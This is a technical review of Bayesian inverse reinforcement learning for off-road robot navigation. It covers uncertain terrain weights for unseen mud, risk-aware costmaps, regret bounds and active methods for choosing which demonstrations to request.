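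Asphalt's entropy is practically zero, so its weight can be treated as fixed at 1. Let p be the probability that grass also has a weight of 1, before the prior excludes the vectors whose weights are all equal. The drives contain no mud, so each of the four mud weights has a probability of ¼ at that stage. With asphalt at 1, the prior excludes only the vector in which all three weights are 1, and this vector holds p/4 of the probability. Dividing what is left by 1 − p/4 gives

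P(w_M = 1) = (1 − p) / (4 − p)

P(w_M = 0) = P(w_M = −1) = P(w_M = −2) = 1 / (4 − p)

mean of w_M = −(2 + p) / (4 − p).

The mean equals the reported −0.687 when p ≈ 0.443. The mud weight is then 1 with probability 0.157 and takes each of the other values with probability 0.281. The normalised entropy of this distribution is

−(0.157 log₂ 0.157 + 3 × 0.281 log₂ 0.281) / 2 ≈ 0.981,

which is also the reported figure. One unknown number therefore accounts for both published results about mud. It also fits the results for grass. After the exclusion, grass has a weight of 1 with probability 0.374, and if its other three weights are about equally likely, its entropy is 0.973. The reported value is 0.974.

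On this reconstruction, the mud weight fell from −0.5 to −0.687 because the prior excluded one vector, not because the robot learned anything about mud. The exclusion also kept the threshold rule from applying to mud. With a uniform prior over all the vectors, mud's entropy would have been 1.00, and the rule would have set its weight to −2.

The grass weight is harder to explain. With the asphalt weight at 1, this prior gives grass a mean weight of −0.6 before the drives, and the reported mean after them is −0.258. The weight rose even though the driver avoided grass, which should normally lower it. The normalising constant missing from the printed likelihood could contribute, because without it any grass cells on the recorded routes raise the grass weight. But if that were the only error, and each grass cell had the same effect, p = 0.443 would imply a mean of about −0.06. The cause can't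 be determined from the published numbers.

The order of grass and mud depends on this. Mud ranks below grass in the uniform model partly because the grass weight rose. In the running example, where the drives lower the grass weight, a robot that plans with the posterior means prefers mud to grass. A corrected program might produce the same order in the village. The Dirichlet prior lets an engineer rank mud below grass from the start, which probably explains the order in that model. Ellis and colleagues don't report the α values they chose, however.

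### What the comparison with a zero default establishes

The maximum entropy method left mud's weight at its starting value of 0.000. The procedure that Wigness and colleagues describe instead draws each starting weight at random between −5 and 5. If asphalt and grass still ended at 0.567 and −0.304, unseen mud would have a 47% chance of ranking below grass and a 44% chance of ranking above asphalt. The baseline's performance at a muddy site therefore depends mostly on mud's starting weight, which is unrelated to the drives.

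The comparison shows that a neutral default can be dangerous, since it led the robot to spend about 90% of one route in mud. The experiment also shows that ranking mud last can keep a robot out of mud in a fairly realistic simulation, where the robot can only follow routes that a heavy vehicle could drive.

The robot experiments don't establish that the robot needed a posterior. If an engineer had kept the other maximum entropy weights and set the mud weight to −0.687 by hand, mud would be 1.25 below asphalt and grass 0.87 below it, a ratio of 1.44. The ratio is 1.34 in both Bayesian models. The hand-set weights would probably have produced similar routes, but Ellis and colleagues didn't include such a baseline.

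The overall scale of the weights also differs between the models. Relative to asphalt, the penalties for grass and mud in the Dirichlet model are both about 1.34 times those in the uniform model. The two priors therefore led to almost the same relative preferences, and the smaller amount of mud in scenario 1 may only reflect a costmap that penalised rough terrain more heavily relative to distance. The grass penalty is 0.87 in the maximum entropy model, compared with 1.26 in the uniform model and 1.69 in the Dirichlet model, which could explain part of the long detour in scenario 2. Rescaling all three sets of weights to give grass the same penalty would have removed the difference in scale.

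The measure of success favours caution too. Ellis and colleagues count the share of the route in mud and assume that mud is bad. None of the scenarios contained safe unfamiliar ground, so a robot that avoided everything new would have had a perfect score, as it would in Lavaland.

### Field trials with a single set of weights

Wigness and colleagues tested a linear terrain reward on a real robot, a Clearpath Husky, which is smaller than the Warthog. They trained it to follow the edge of the road, to move covertly by staying close to buildings, and to drive around danger zones marked on its map. The main test area was a training facility built to resemble a village, with gravel and dirt roads.

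The experiments compared each of the robot's routes with one that a person drove between the same points. The measure, the modified Hausdorff distance, is the average distance from each point on the robot's route to the nearest point on the human route. The baseline planner accounted for obstacles but not terrain. The table gives mean distances in metres. For tests with several pairs of start and goal points, it gives the unweighted average of the pairs' means.

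| Behaviour | Drives | Test | Learned weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road edge, original site | 6 | 1 pair | 3.04 | 4.11 |
| Road edge, village | 6 | 7 pairs | 2.58 | 3.27 |
| Covert movement | 4 | 1 pair | 1.42 | 5.20 |
| Danger zones | 12 | 3 pairs | 1.19 | 1.34 |

The road-edge result in the village is useful evidence of transfer because all six demonstration drives came from a paved junction in a wooded area. The robot was closer to the human route than the baseline was at six of the seven pairs, and at two further pairs with only one trial each. At the seventh pair, where the robot left the road, its mean distance from the human route was 4.17 m, compared with 3.22 m for the baseline.

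These differences are small relative to the measurement error. The robot's GPS was off by 2 to 3 m in some places near buildings. Wigness and colleagues corrected each route by aligning its start with a surveyed point, but this can't remove an error that changes along the route. For the danger zones, they used a surveying instrument that tracked a prism on the robot. Those distances are more reliable, but the measure doesn't suit the task, because a route can stay close to the human one on average and still enter a danger zone.

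The covert behaviour had the largest advantage over the baseline. The team collected the drives for it, retrained the weights and tested the robot within the last few hours of the field campaign, which supports the claim that a few drives can be enough when the map contains the right features. The result is weaker evidence about the quality of the learned weights, because the baseline had no reason to stay near buildings.

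Another experiment resembled the problem of unseen mud. Each time a person took over and demonstrated a route, the program retrained the weights onboard the robot for up to 30 seconds. After three drives along the road edge, the robot planned a route over the grass, and a fourth drive corrected this. Wigness and colleagues then added danger zones to the map, which none of the four drives had involved. The robot's next plan went straight through one, and two more drives taught it to go around them.

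The weight for danger zones, which no drive had constrained, led to a dangerous plan on a real robot, and a person noticed it before any harm occurred. The program gave no warning because it kept only one set of weights. A posterior would have shown that this weight was unchanged from the prior. Nobody has repeated the trials with a posterior, so they support using a linear model and a small number of drives, but not the Bayesian part of the method.

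### Bayesian weights in an airport

Okal and Arras used Bayesian IRL to teach a real robot the five airport behaviours mentioned earlier. The reward was a weighted sum of features, as it was for terrain.

Their most detailed numbers come from a pedestrian simulator. They drove the robot 10 times with a joystick and learned weights for its distance to people, its distance to the lines between people who belong together, and its heading relative to the goal. The robot then planned routes between 25 pairs of start and goal points. It passed tests for keeping out of people's personal space and not cutting through groups, and did significantly better on them than a standard planner that treated people as obstacles. Its routes were longer and had more turns, but not significantly so. The tests measured nearly the same distances as the reward, so they mainly confirm that the planner used the learned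 weights and that the weights had the intended effect.

The program turned the posterior into a single cost function before the robot planned. Okal and Arras also report good results with the MAP estimate, which discards the spread of the distribution. Their experiments therefore show that Bayesian IRL can be practical in a crowd, but not whether a robot drives more safely when it takes the remaining uncertainty into account.

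### Uncertain costs on full-size vehicles

More recent experiments do include uncertainty about costs in the costmap, but they use neural networks instead of a posterior over a few weights. For *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023), Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues trained 16 networks on about an hour of human driving. Each network converts LiDAR features such as height, slope and roughness into a costmap. The spread of the 16 costs for a cell shows how uncertain its cost is, and the program summarises them with conditional value at risk (CVaR).

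The experiment used a Yamaha all-terrain vehicle on a course of about 1.6 km with slopes and tall grass. A safety driver took over when the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or had missed a waypoint.

| Costmap | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle height only | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Learned, lowest 10% of costs | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
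| Learned, mean cost | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Learned, highest 10% of costs | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

Learning the costs roughly halved the number of interventions, but the cautious setting didn't reduce it further. That setting did change the vehicle's behaviour, for example by making it take a longer way around grass about 25 cm high that it crossed with some of the other settings. With 16 networks, the highest 10% is one or two of them, so a single unusual network can determine the cost of a cell. The training data already included steep slopes and drives through tall grass, so the course doesn't test how the vehicle handles terrain missing from that data.

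When Triest and colleagues replaced the networks with linear models, the costmaps hardly changed with the CVaR setting. This is because the maximum entropy likelihood has a single peak in every direction that the data determine, so linear models trained on the same drives end up with nearly the same weights. Their weights for an unseen feature can differ only as much as their starting weights do. An engineer who sets the range of starting weights for a linear ensemble is therefore unknowingly choosing a prior for unseen terrain such as mud. The linear models were otherwise competitive, with planned routes that were on average 1.85 m from the human ones, compared with 1.79 m for the best network and 3.22 m for the obstacle-height costmap.

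*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing unseen terrain on a real vehicle. Its single network gives each map cell a probability distribution over possible costs, and was trained on about half of a dataset containing roughly four hours of driving. The network also learns to fill in parts of the map that the sensors can't see yet. The program adjusts its caution to the vehicle's speed, with more caution when the vehicle drives fast and less when it makes little progress. This is a simple protection against stopping because everything looks risky.

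The vehicle drove a snowy course of about 1.4 km. Traffic cones blocked the trail at one point, and the training data contained no cones.

| Costmap | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |
| Learned, without CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Hand-designed formula, tuned by IRL | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Small network, no filling in of the map | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |

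In an outdoor test, a full-size vehicle without CVaR planned a route through the cones. With CVaR, it drove around them on the grass, which is how a robot should treat an unfamiliar hazard. The evidence is weak, however. Both collisions happened in the run without CVaR, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time if the two versions were equally likely to collide. Triest and colleagues also claim 80% fewer navigation errors, but this figure seems to count collisions twice, once on their own and again as interventions. It also compares the cautious version with the small network, so it combines the effect of CVaR with the effect of filling in the map.

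The distribution over costs mixes uncertainty about what is in a cell with uncertainty about what cost the cell should have, so it isn't a posterior over reward weights either. A network's predictions also aren't guaranteed to be uncertain for objects absent from its training data. Triest and colleagues acknowledge that a more principled treatment might work better outside the training data. With a linear reward, the marginal posterior for the weight of an unseen feature is as wide as its prior by construction, provided the map identifies the feature.

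Disagreement between costmaps can also represent differences between people. In *PATH*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 225 remote-controlled off-road drives from 15 operators. Their network produces several costmaps, each learned from a different sample of these drives. A questionnaire about the operator's preferences sets the CVaR level, so cautious operators get routes based on the higher costs. The recommended routes were on average 0.17 m from those of aggressive drivers and 0.15 m from those of conservative ones. Operators also reported less workload on a questionnaire, with a mean score of 22.2 with the recommendations and 34.7 without them. The experiment shows that CVaR can adapt a route to a driver's taste, but not that the chosen level is safe on ground that none of the operators drove on.

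Uncertainty in the map is a separate problem. *ProTrav* (2026) includes uncertainty about ground height in the terrain cost, and a coefficient sets how strongly the planner penalises that uncertainty. In simulation, the robot tilted less than with a conventional terrain map even when this coefficient was zero, so part of the improvement came from the better map rather than from the planner's caution. The same could be true of other systems that introduce a new model and a cautious planner together.

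### A test protocol

A fair test of the Bayesian method has to separate the effect of the posterior from the effect of pessimism alone. The protocol below is a proposal based on the gaps in these experiments. It compares four planning methods that use the same drives, route planner and conversion from rewards to costs.

| Planner | Weight of an unseen terrain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
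| Best-fitting weights, neutral default | 0 | How bad is the problem? |
| Best-fitting weights, pessimistic default | Lowest value on the grid | How much does plain pessimism help? |
| Posterior means | Mean of the prior | Does the posterior help without a caution rule? |
| Posterior with a caution rule | Set by the rule | Does the rule add anything? |

The pessimistic default needs no Bayesian computation. The engineer lists the terrains missing from the training map and gives each the lowest weight. On an unseen terrain, this produces the same weight as the threshold rule, so a test with only mud can't distinguish the two. The test sites should therefore include terrain for which the drives provide only a little evidence. Grass that is always rough at the training site would be suitable, as would sand that the driver could have avoided only by a long detour.

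The team should leave out one terrain at a time from the training drives and test the robot where that terrain occurs. Some of the held-out terrains should be harmful, such as deep mud, and others harmless, such as firm gravel, so that the test also reveals whether a planner takes unnecessary detours around anything new. The team needs to judge harm by a measurement that doesn't depend on the learned weights, such as wheel slip, energy use or how often the robot gets stuck. For each run, they should record the distance driven on harmful ground, the total distance, the time taken and the number of interventions.

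**Noisy perception.** The robot should use the labels of a real classifier, or at least correct labels with added errors. A calculation with the weights from the uniform model shows what could go wrong. If the classifier mislabels a fraction m of muddy cells as asphalt, the average weight that the planner assigns to muddy ground is

(1 − m) × (−0.687) + m × 1.

This exceeds the grass weight of −0.258 once m is above 25%. With mud at −2, m would have to be above 58%. A lower mud weight also gives some protection against labelling errors. The real limits are probably lower, though, because a planner that searches for the highest-reward route will link the mislabelled cells together.

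Errors during training can do more damage. Suppose the classifier labels 1% of asphalt cells as mud at a site that has none. The recorded drives then appear to cross mud regularly, and the program may infer that the driver accepts it. The pessimistic default fails too, because the training map now contains mud. As part of the test, the team should therefore repeat the training with noisy labels and compare each marginal with its prior to see whether the false mud has changed it. Counting a terrain as unseen when it has fewer than a minimum number of cells might solve the problem, but somebody has to choose that number.

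The number of different sites matters more than the number of runs at each. If two planners were equally good, one of them would win at every site a quarter of the time with three sites, but only 3% of the time with six. Six is the smallest number at which winning at every site is significant at the usual 5% level. Different sites should also have different training drives where possible, since a lucky or unlucky set of drives affects every run that depends on it. Repeated runs at one site are still useful for measuring the effect of mapping errors.

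The team should use other sites to fix the grid of weights, the prior, β and the caution setting before the test. The report should also state how often the caution rule changed a weight, which it never did in the simulated village.

Tests on a real vehicle should come last, with a safety driver and a substitute for the most dangerous ground. Wigness and colleagues represented explosive devices as circles on a map, and a team could similarly mark harmless ground as "deep mud". This tests whether the robot plans around an unseen label, but not whether the classifier would recognise real mud, so at least one site should have real mud that the vehicle can be pulled out of.

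## Deciding whether to ask for more demonstrations

After a few drives, an engineer can send the robot out or ask the driver for another demonstration. The posterior helps with this decision because it shows how much the robot might lose by acting on the demonstrations so far. At the fork with three cells of mud on one branch and three of grass on the other, a robot that plans with the mean weights takes the mud. After three drives along route A, the posterior gives a 17% probability that this choice is a mistake because mud is worse than grass.

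### A bound on the loss

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the posterior into a high-confidence limit on the robot's regret, here called its loss. Their program takes these steps:

1. Draw N sets of weights from the posterior.
2. For each set, find the best policy and subtract the value of the robot's policy from its value.
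3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Return the loss in position k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉.

Here α is the quantile of interest, such as 0.95, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The term with z corrects for sampling error by moving a few places up the sorted list. The ceiling brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.

For the robot that takes the mud, the posterior gives these losses:

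| Loss | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.827 | 0.124 | 0.043 | 0.006 |

The loss is at most 3 with probability 95.1%, so the 95% quantile is 3. A program that evaluates all 64 weight vectors can report this figure directly. With 1,000 samples, the posterior is not known exactly, so the formula allows for sampling error by selecting the 961st smallest loss, usually 6, instead of the 950th.

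The formula relies on a normal approximation that fails for small samples. With 28 samples, it returns the largest loss, which exceeds the true 95% quantile only 76% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes at least 59 samples. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) avoids the problem by using the exact binomial distribution.

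Both versions also assume independent samples, which a random walk doesn't produce. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) therefore draws 10,000 samples, discards the first 100 and keeps every 20th of the rest, leaving 495.

### How well the bounds held

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grids of 81 cells with eight kinds of terrain. They scaled the weights so that the absolute values added up to 1, since doubling all the weights would double every loss. The table compares their bound with an older one by Syed and Schapire, which depends only on how precisely the driver's feature counts can be estimated from the demonstrations.

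| Demonstrations | 1 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior bound, 95% quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Older bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

With these weights and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the older bound is still too loose to be useful after nine demonstrations. The posterior bound reached 0.94 with one demonstration, and the older bound would need 23,146 to match it. The posterior bound was at or above the true loss in 98% of the grids.

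A correct calculation should achieve that success rate, because the test drew the true weights at random and the program used a uniform prior. The result shows that the calculation works when the prior is right and the demonstrations are perfect and 100 steps long.

In a second experiment, Brown and Niekum used the bound to rank three ways of driving on a simulated motorway after one demonstration of safe driving. For comparison, they also computed a worst-case bound that puts all the weight on the feature whose count differs most from the demonstration's.

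| Policy | Collisions | Posterior bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, aims at other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last, because that driver's choice of lane differs from the demonstration more often than the other drivers collide. The worst-case bound could similarly misrank policies on terrain if a robot crosses a dangerous patch only briefly.

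### Two tests for stopping

Once someone chooses an acceptable loss, the robot can stop asking for demonstrations when the bound on its loss falls below that level. In Brown and Niekum's first example, a small grid with three demonstrations, the posterior bounds were below 0.0074 after the second demonstration. The worst-case bound required the third demonstration, even though that demonstration added no information about the reward.

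An acceptable loss is hard to choose in units of reward. Trinh and colleagues therefore propose two tests that use percentages:

normalised loss = (V* − V_robot) / (V* − V_random)

improvement = (V_robot − V_base) / V_base

V* is the value of the best policy, V_random is the value of a policy that moves at random, and V_base is the value of a baseline policy the engineer already trusts. Under the first test, the robot stops asking for demonstrations when a high quantile of the normalised loss is below a threshold such as 0.3. A loss of 0 means the robot's policy is as good as possible, and a loss of 1 means it is no better than moving at random. Under the second test, the robot stops asking when a low quantile of the improvement over the baseline exceeds a chosen margin, such as 20%.

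The experiments used a grid, a driving task, a simulated lunar lander and a robot that had to avoid lava. The tests were scored by F1, which is 1 for a perfect record and falls when the program stops too early or continues when it could stop. On the grid and the driving task, the first test scored close to 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that checks the policy against held-out demonstrations. A rule that stops once the policy stays the same for several demonstrations needed slightly fewer, but often stopped with a poor policy. The improvement test scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in all settings. Abbeel and Ng's bound would have required 64,963 demonstrations for a normalised loss of 0.5 and 1.6 million for 0.1.

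Eleven people then taught the grid and driving tasks themselves and rated the resulting policies from 1 to 5.

| Stopping rule | States shown, grid | States shown, driving | Rating, grid | Rating, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low normalised loss | 22% | 25% | 4.31 | 4.15 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 69% | 3.47 | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 60% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, which picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people choose more informative demonstrations.

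Both formulas require care when applied to terrain. At the fork, a random policy takes each branch half the time, so the normalised loss is 2 whenever the robot picks the worse branch, whether the mud is slightly worse than grass or deep enough to sink the robot. An engineer who worries about rare disasters should keep the loss in reward units and set a maximum acceptable loss.

The improvement formula gives the wrong sign when the baseline route's value is negative, as it often is with terrain rewards. If the baseline route is worth −10 and the robot's route −5, the formula gives an improvement of −50%, even though the robot's route is better. Dividing by the absolute value of V_base fixes the sign. The percentage still depends on the overall level of the weights, which the robot can't infer from demonstrations where the possible routes are equally long.

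### What the bounds take for granted

Each bound is computed from posterior samples, so it can be no more reliable than the prior and the model of the demonstrator. In the example, the 95% bound on the loss from taking the mud is 3. If the engineer moves 10% of mud's prior probability to a weight of −10, the same three drives give a bound of 24. Because the drives contain no mud, they can't show which bound is right. Brown and Niekum call the best choice of prior for such bounds an open question.

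Trusting the driver too much makes the bound too low. When simulated demonstrators made a random move 20% of the time, Brown and Niekum got reliable bounds with a confidence parameter (the α of Ramachandran and Amir's model) above 1 and up to 10. At 50, the program treated the random moves as deliberate choices, and the bound often fell below the true loss. Trinh and colleagues found their first test fairly robust. Wrong decisions to stop stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The model allows for random mistakes, but a driver who avoids grass out of habit would produce a low bound and a wrong policy.

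The bound also applies only to the map used to compute it. After one drive along route A, the probability that grass is better than asphalt is just under 5%, so the 95% bound on the loss at the training site is already zero. The robot passes the test there even though the drive gave no information about mud. An engineer should compute the bound on a map of the site where the robot will work, or on several plausible maps if the site is unknown.

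### One drive at a muddy site

Suppose the bound at the new site is too high, and the engineer asks for one more drive. The driver chooses between two routes that are identical except that one crosses 2 cells of grass and the other 2 cells of mud, and takes the grass. With β = 1, the likelihood is σ(2(w_G − w_M)). Multiplying the posterior from the three earlier drives by this likelihood gives a new posterior:

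| | Mean before | Mean after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Grass | −1.31 | −0.84 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Mud | −0.50 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The order of grass and mud reverses, so a robot that plans with the mean weights now takes the grass at the fork. More drives along route A could not have reversed the order.

The mean grass weight rises even though the driver has shown nothing new about grass and asphalt. If the grass weight were −2, the bottom of the grid, no mud weight could be lower, and the driver would have had no reason to prefer grass. The choice therefore makes the lowest grass weights less probable, as well as the highest mud weights. The choice had a probability of only 32% under the posterior before the drive, and because it was unexpected, the grass weight is now more uncertain than before. A program that stops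 asking for demonstrations once each marginal is narrow enough would treat this drive as a partial setback, even though the drive corrected the robot's choice.

The expected loss at the fork falls from 0.68 to 0.36. There is still a 10.5% probability that mud is better than grass, so the 95% bound stays at 3. If the driver independently makes the same choice again, that probability falls to 1.7% and the bound falls to zero.

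### Choosing what to ask next

A program can rank possible questions before anyone answers them. One measure is the expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the true weights. The second part removes questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the person is indifferent. After three drives along route A, three possible choices for the driver score as follows:

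| Choice offered to the driver | Expected gain (bits) | Could the answer change the robot's branch? |
|---|---|---|
| Route A or route B again | 0.12 | No |
| 2 cells of grass or 2 of mud | 0.42 | Yes |
| 2 cells of asphalt or 2 of mud | 0.42 | No |

The last two choices are equally informative about the weights. But asking the driver to choose between asphalt and mud wouldn't change the robot's route. If the driver prefers asphalt, the mean mud weight falls only to −0.91, which is still above grass at −1.22. If the driver prefers mud, the case for driving through it is even stronger. When the goal is a better route, the program should therefore measure information about the route, or the loss itself.

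*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) computes the bound on the loss separately for each possible starting place. Its algorithm, ActiveVaR, asks the person for the right move at the place with the highest bound, updates the posterior and repeats until every bound is below a threshold. In a second version, the robot shows a route from that place and the person marks its good and bad parts, so the person only has to recognise good driving.

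The benefit of ActiveVaR over random questions depends on how rare the informative places are. On a grid with few informative places, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01. On grids with many varied features, the version of ActiveVaR that uses marked routes did only slightly better than random questions. An older method that maximises information about the reward learned more per marked route, but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

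In a table-setting task, the program picked the riskiest of 50 random arrangements of objects and asked where to put a vase or a spoon. This led to smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements. An engineer could adapt the idea to terrain by generating candidate sites and asking for a demonstration drive at the one with the highest bound. ActiveVaR can still request a demonstration in the wrong place, because a high bound for one starting place may come from an uncertain choice much later on the route. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example.

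**Asking about the weights themselves.** In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the program asks the person to pick the best of a few candidate sets of weights, judging each by the behaviour it would produce on a training map. Alternatively, the person sets one to three weights while the program fixes the others. The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(β × the true reward of the behaviour the answer produces). The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain.

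These questions are well suited to features that demonstrators avoid, because they can reveal preferences among options a good driver would never take. A drive along the road shows only that the road is best. If both candidate sets of weights lead the robot off the road, one over gravel and the other over grass, the person's answer shows which surface they consider less bad. In simulation, the program asked 20 questions per experiment, and about five small random questions were enough to outperform a single choice from the full list of reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues used only simulated people. They also acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature missing from the training map, so learning the weight of mud requires a map that contains mud.

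**Asking until the policy is good enough.** To reach its target, a regret of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* uses a method called PAC-EIG. The method compares the robot's move in each cell with every alternative and records whether it is correct, nearly correct or wrong. A move is wrong if it loses at least ε(1 − γ) when the robot acts perfectly afterwards. The program then asks for a drive from the starting place that should reveal most about these labels. As long as no policy meets the target, some question has an expected gain of at least

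δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|),

where |A| is the number of moves and |S| the number of cells. The initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by this minimum limits the expected number of questions.

For 100 cells, four moves, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion questions, which is far too high to plan by. In the experiments, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited cells met the target of ε = δ = 0.1 on a 100-cell grid after 50 questions, each about a single move. On a smaller grid with mud, water and lava of unknown cost, the method found the best policy within 10 full drives in all 16 trials, as did a method that maximises information about the reward. ActiveVaR roughly matched both on another grid where the robot could start anywhere.

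*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* also shows how an earlier method can fail by asking for demonstrations where the person's next move is hardest to predict. On the grid with mud, one cell is a trap that no move can escape, so all moves there are equally good and equally likely. The earlier method asked for a demonstration at that cell every time and learned nothing from it.

PAC-EIG assumes a known β and defines its probability of success under the posterior, so its guarantee depends on the prior and the driver model as much as the other bounds do. PAC-EIG does have a practical advantage for vehicles, because people find it more natural to drive for a while than to name the right move in a series of unrelated snapshots.

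### Corrections and comparisons

A new drive takes time, and reaching a muddy site may be the hardest part. The engineer could instead show the driver two routes on a screen, one crossing 2 cells of grass and the other 2 cells of mud, and ask which is better. If the driver answers as reliably as they drive, the likelihood is σ(2(w_G − w_M)) and the means move to −0.84 and −1.39, the same as after the real drive. On a real map, a drive usually provides more information than one comparison, because the driver rejects many routes at once.

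Comparisons can also show how bad a terrain is, which is hard to learn from repeated drives on the road. If asphalt is worth −1 per cell and the driver would rather cross 2 cells of mud than 12 of asphalt, mud is probably no worse than −6 per cell. Asking about shorter detours narrows the range. But the answers need their own value of β, because a person looking at a screen can't tell how deep the mud is and may be less reliable than when driving.

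Corrections are another cheap source of evidence. The robot shows or starts its planned route, and the person changes part of it. Losey and O'Malley assume only that the change is an improvement, so the person needn't demonstrate the best route. Their update is

new weights = old weights + K × (corrected feature counts − planned feature counts).

The matrix K makes larger changes to more uncertain weights. The method, a Kalman filter, also updates the uncertainty after each correction. A program that keeps the full posterior can treat a correction as a comparison between the planned route and the corrected one. If the robot plans to take the mud at the fork and the driver moves it to the grass, the likelihood is σ(3(w_G − w_M)). The mean mud weight falls to −1.48 and the mean grass weight rises to −0.79. These changes are slightly larger than after the extra drive because the routes differ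 by three cells instead of two.

A correction is informative only if it changes the count of a feature whose weight is uncertain. In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, a robot arm carried coffee near a laptop and a table. When the laptop was far from the planned path, small corrections taught the robot nothing about it. Their program therefore searched 48 arrangements of the scene for the one that would reduce the uncertainty most. It could do this before seeing the correction, because in a Kalman filter the new uncertainty doesn't depend on what the person does. Choosing the scene helped most when the robot already knew one preference well and another poorly, as with asphalt and mud.

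For terrain, a sensible order is to start with comparisons to find out which unseen terrains matter, then use corrections on a simulated map, and save real drives for terrain whose effect on the vehicle nobody can judge from a picture. If the person doesn't know whether the mud will hold the robot, neither a comparison nor a drive will settle it safely, so somebody has to measure the ground or test it with a vehicle that can be pulled out.

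### When nobody can answer

A robot in a disaster area may have no radio link, so the engineer should ask the questions before it leaves. The program can use an aerial image or an old map to plan the likely trips, compute the bound for each, and list the pairs of terrains whose order would change a route. The list for the fork contains only one pair, and a single answer about that pair can reverse the robot's choice.

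The robot needs a rule for handling any remaining doubts without human help. Losey and O'Malley's robot plans for the worst of several sets of weights: the estimate and others one standard deviation away. After the three drives along route A, a robot following this rule still drives through the mud, because the weight one standard deviation below the mean is −1.6 for mud and about −2.1 for grass. CVaR has the same weakness, and cautious planning can't replace information missing from the demonstrations.

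A safer arrangement uses the baseline from the second stopping test. The engineer supplies a route or behaviour that is known to be acceptable, such as staying on the road or going back the way the robot came. The robot leaves this baseline only if the new route is better with high probability, and stops if the baseline is blocked and the bound on every alternative is too high. This works only if stopping is safe, which it may not be on a flooding road.

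The robot should also store a map of each place where it had to fall back on the baseline. Liampas proposes collecting these maps into batches and asking about them together. In his simulations, the posterior never settled on one reward function when the person gave a single answer for the whole batch, so the person had to answer each question separately for every map. A batch of ten maps therefore saves the program work but still requires ten answers per question from the person.
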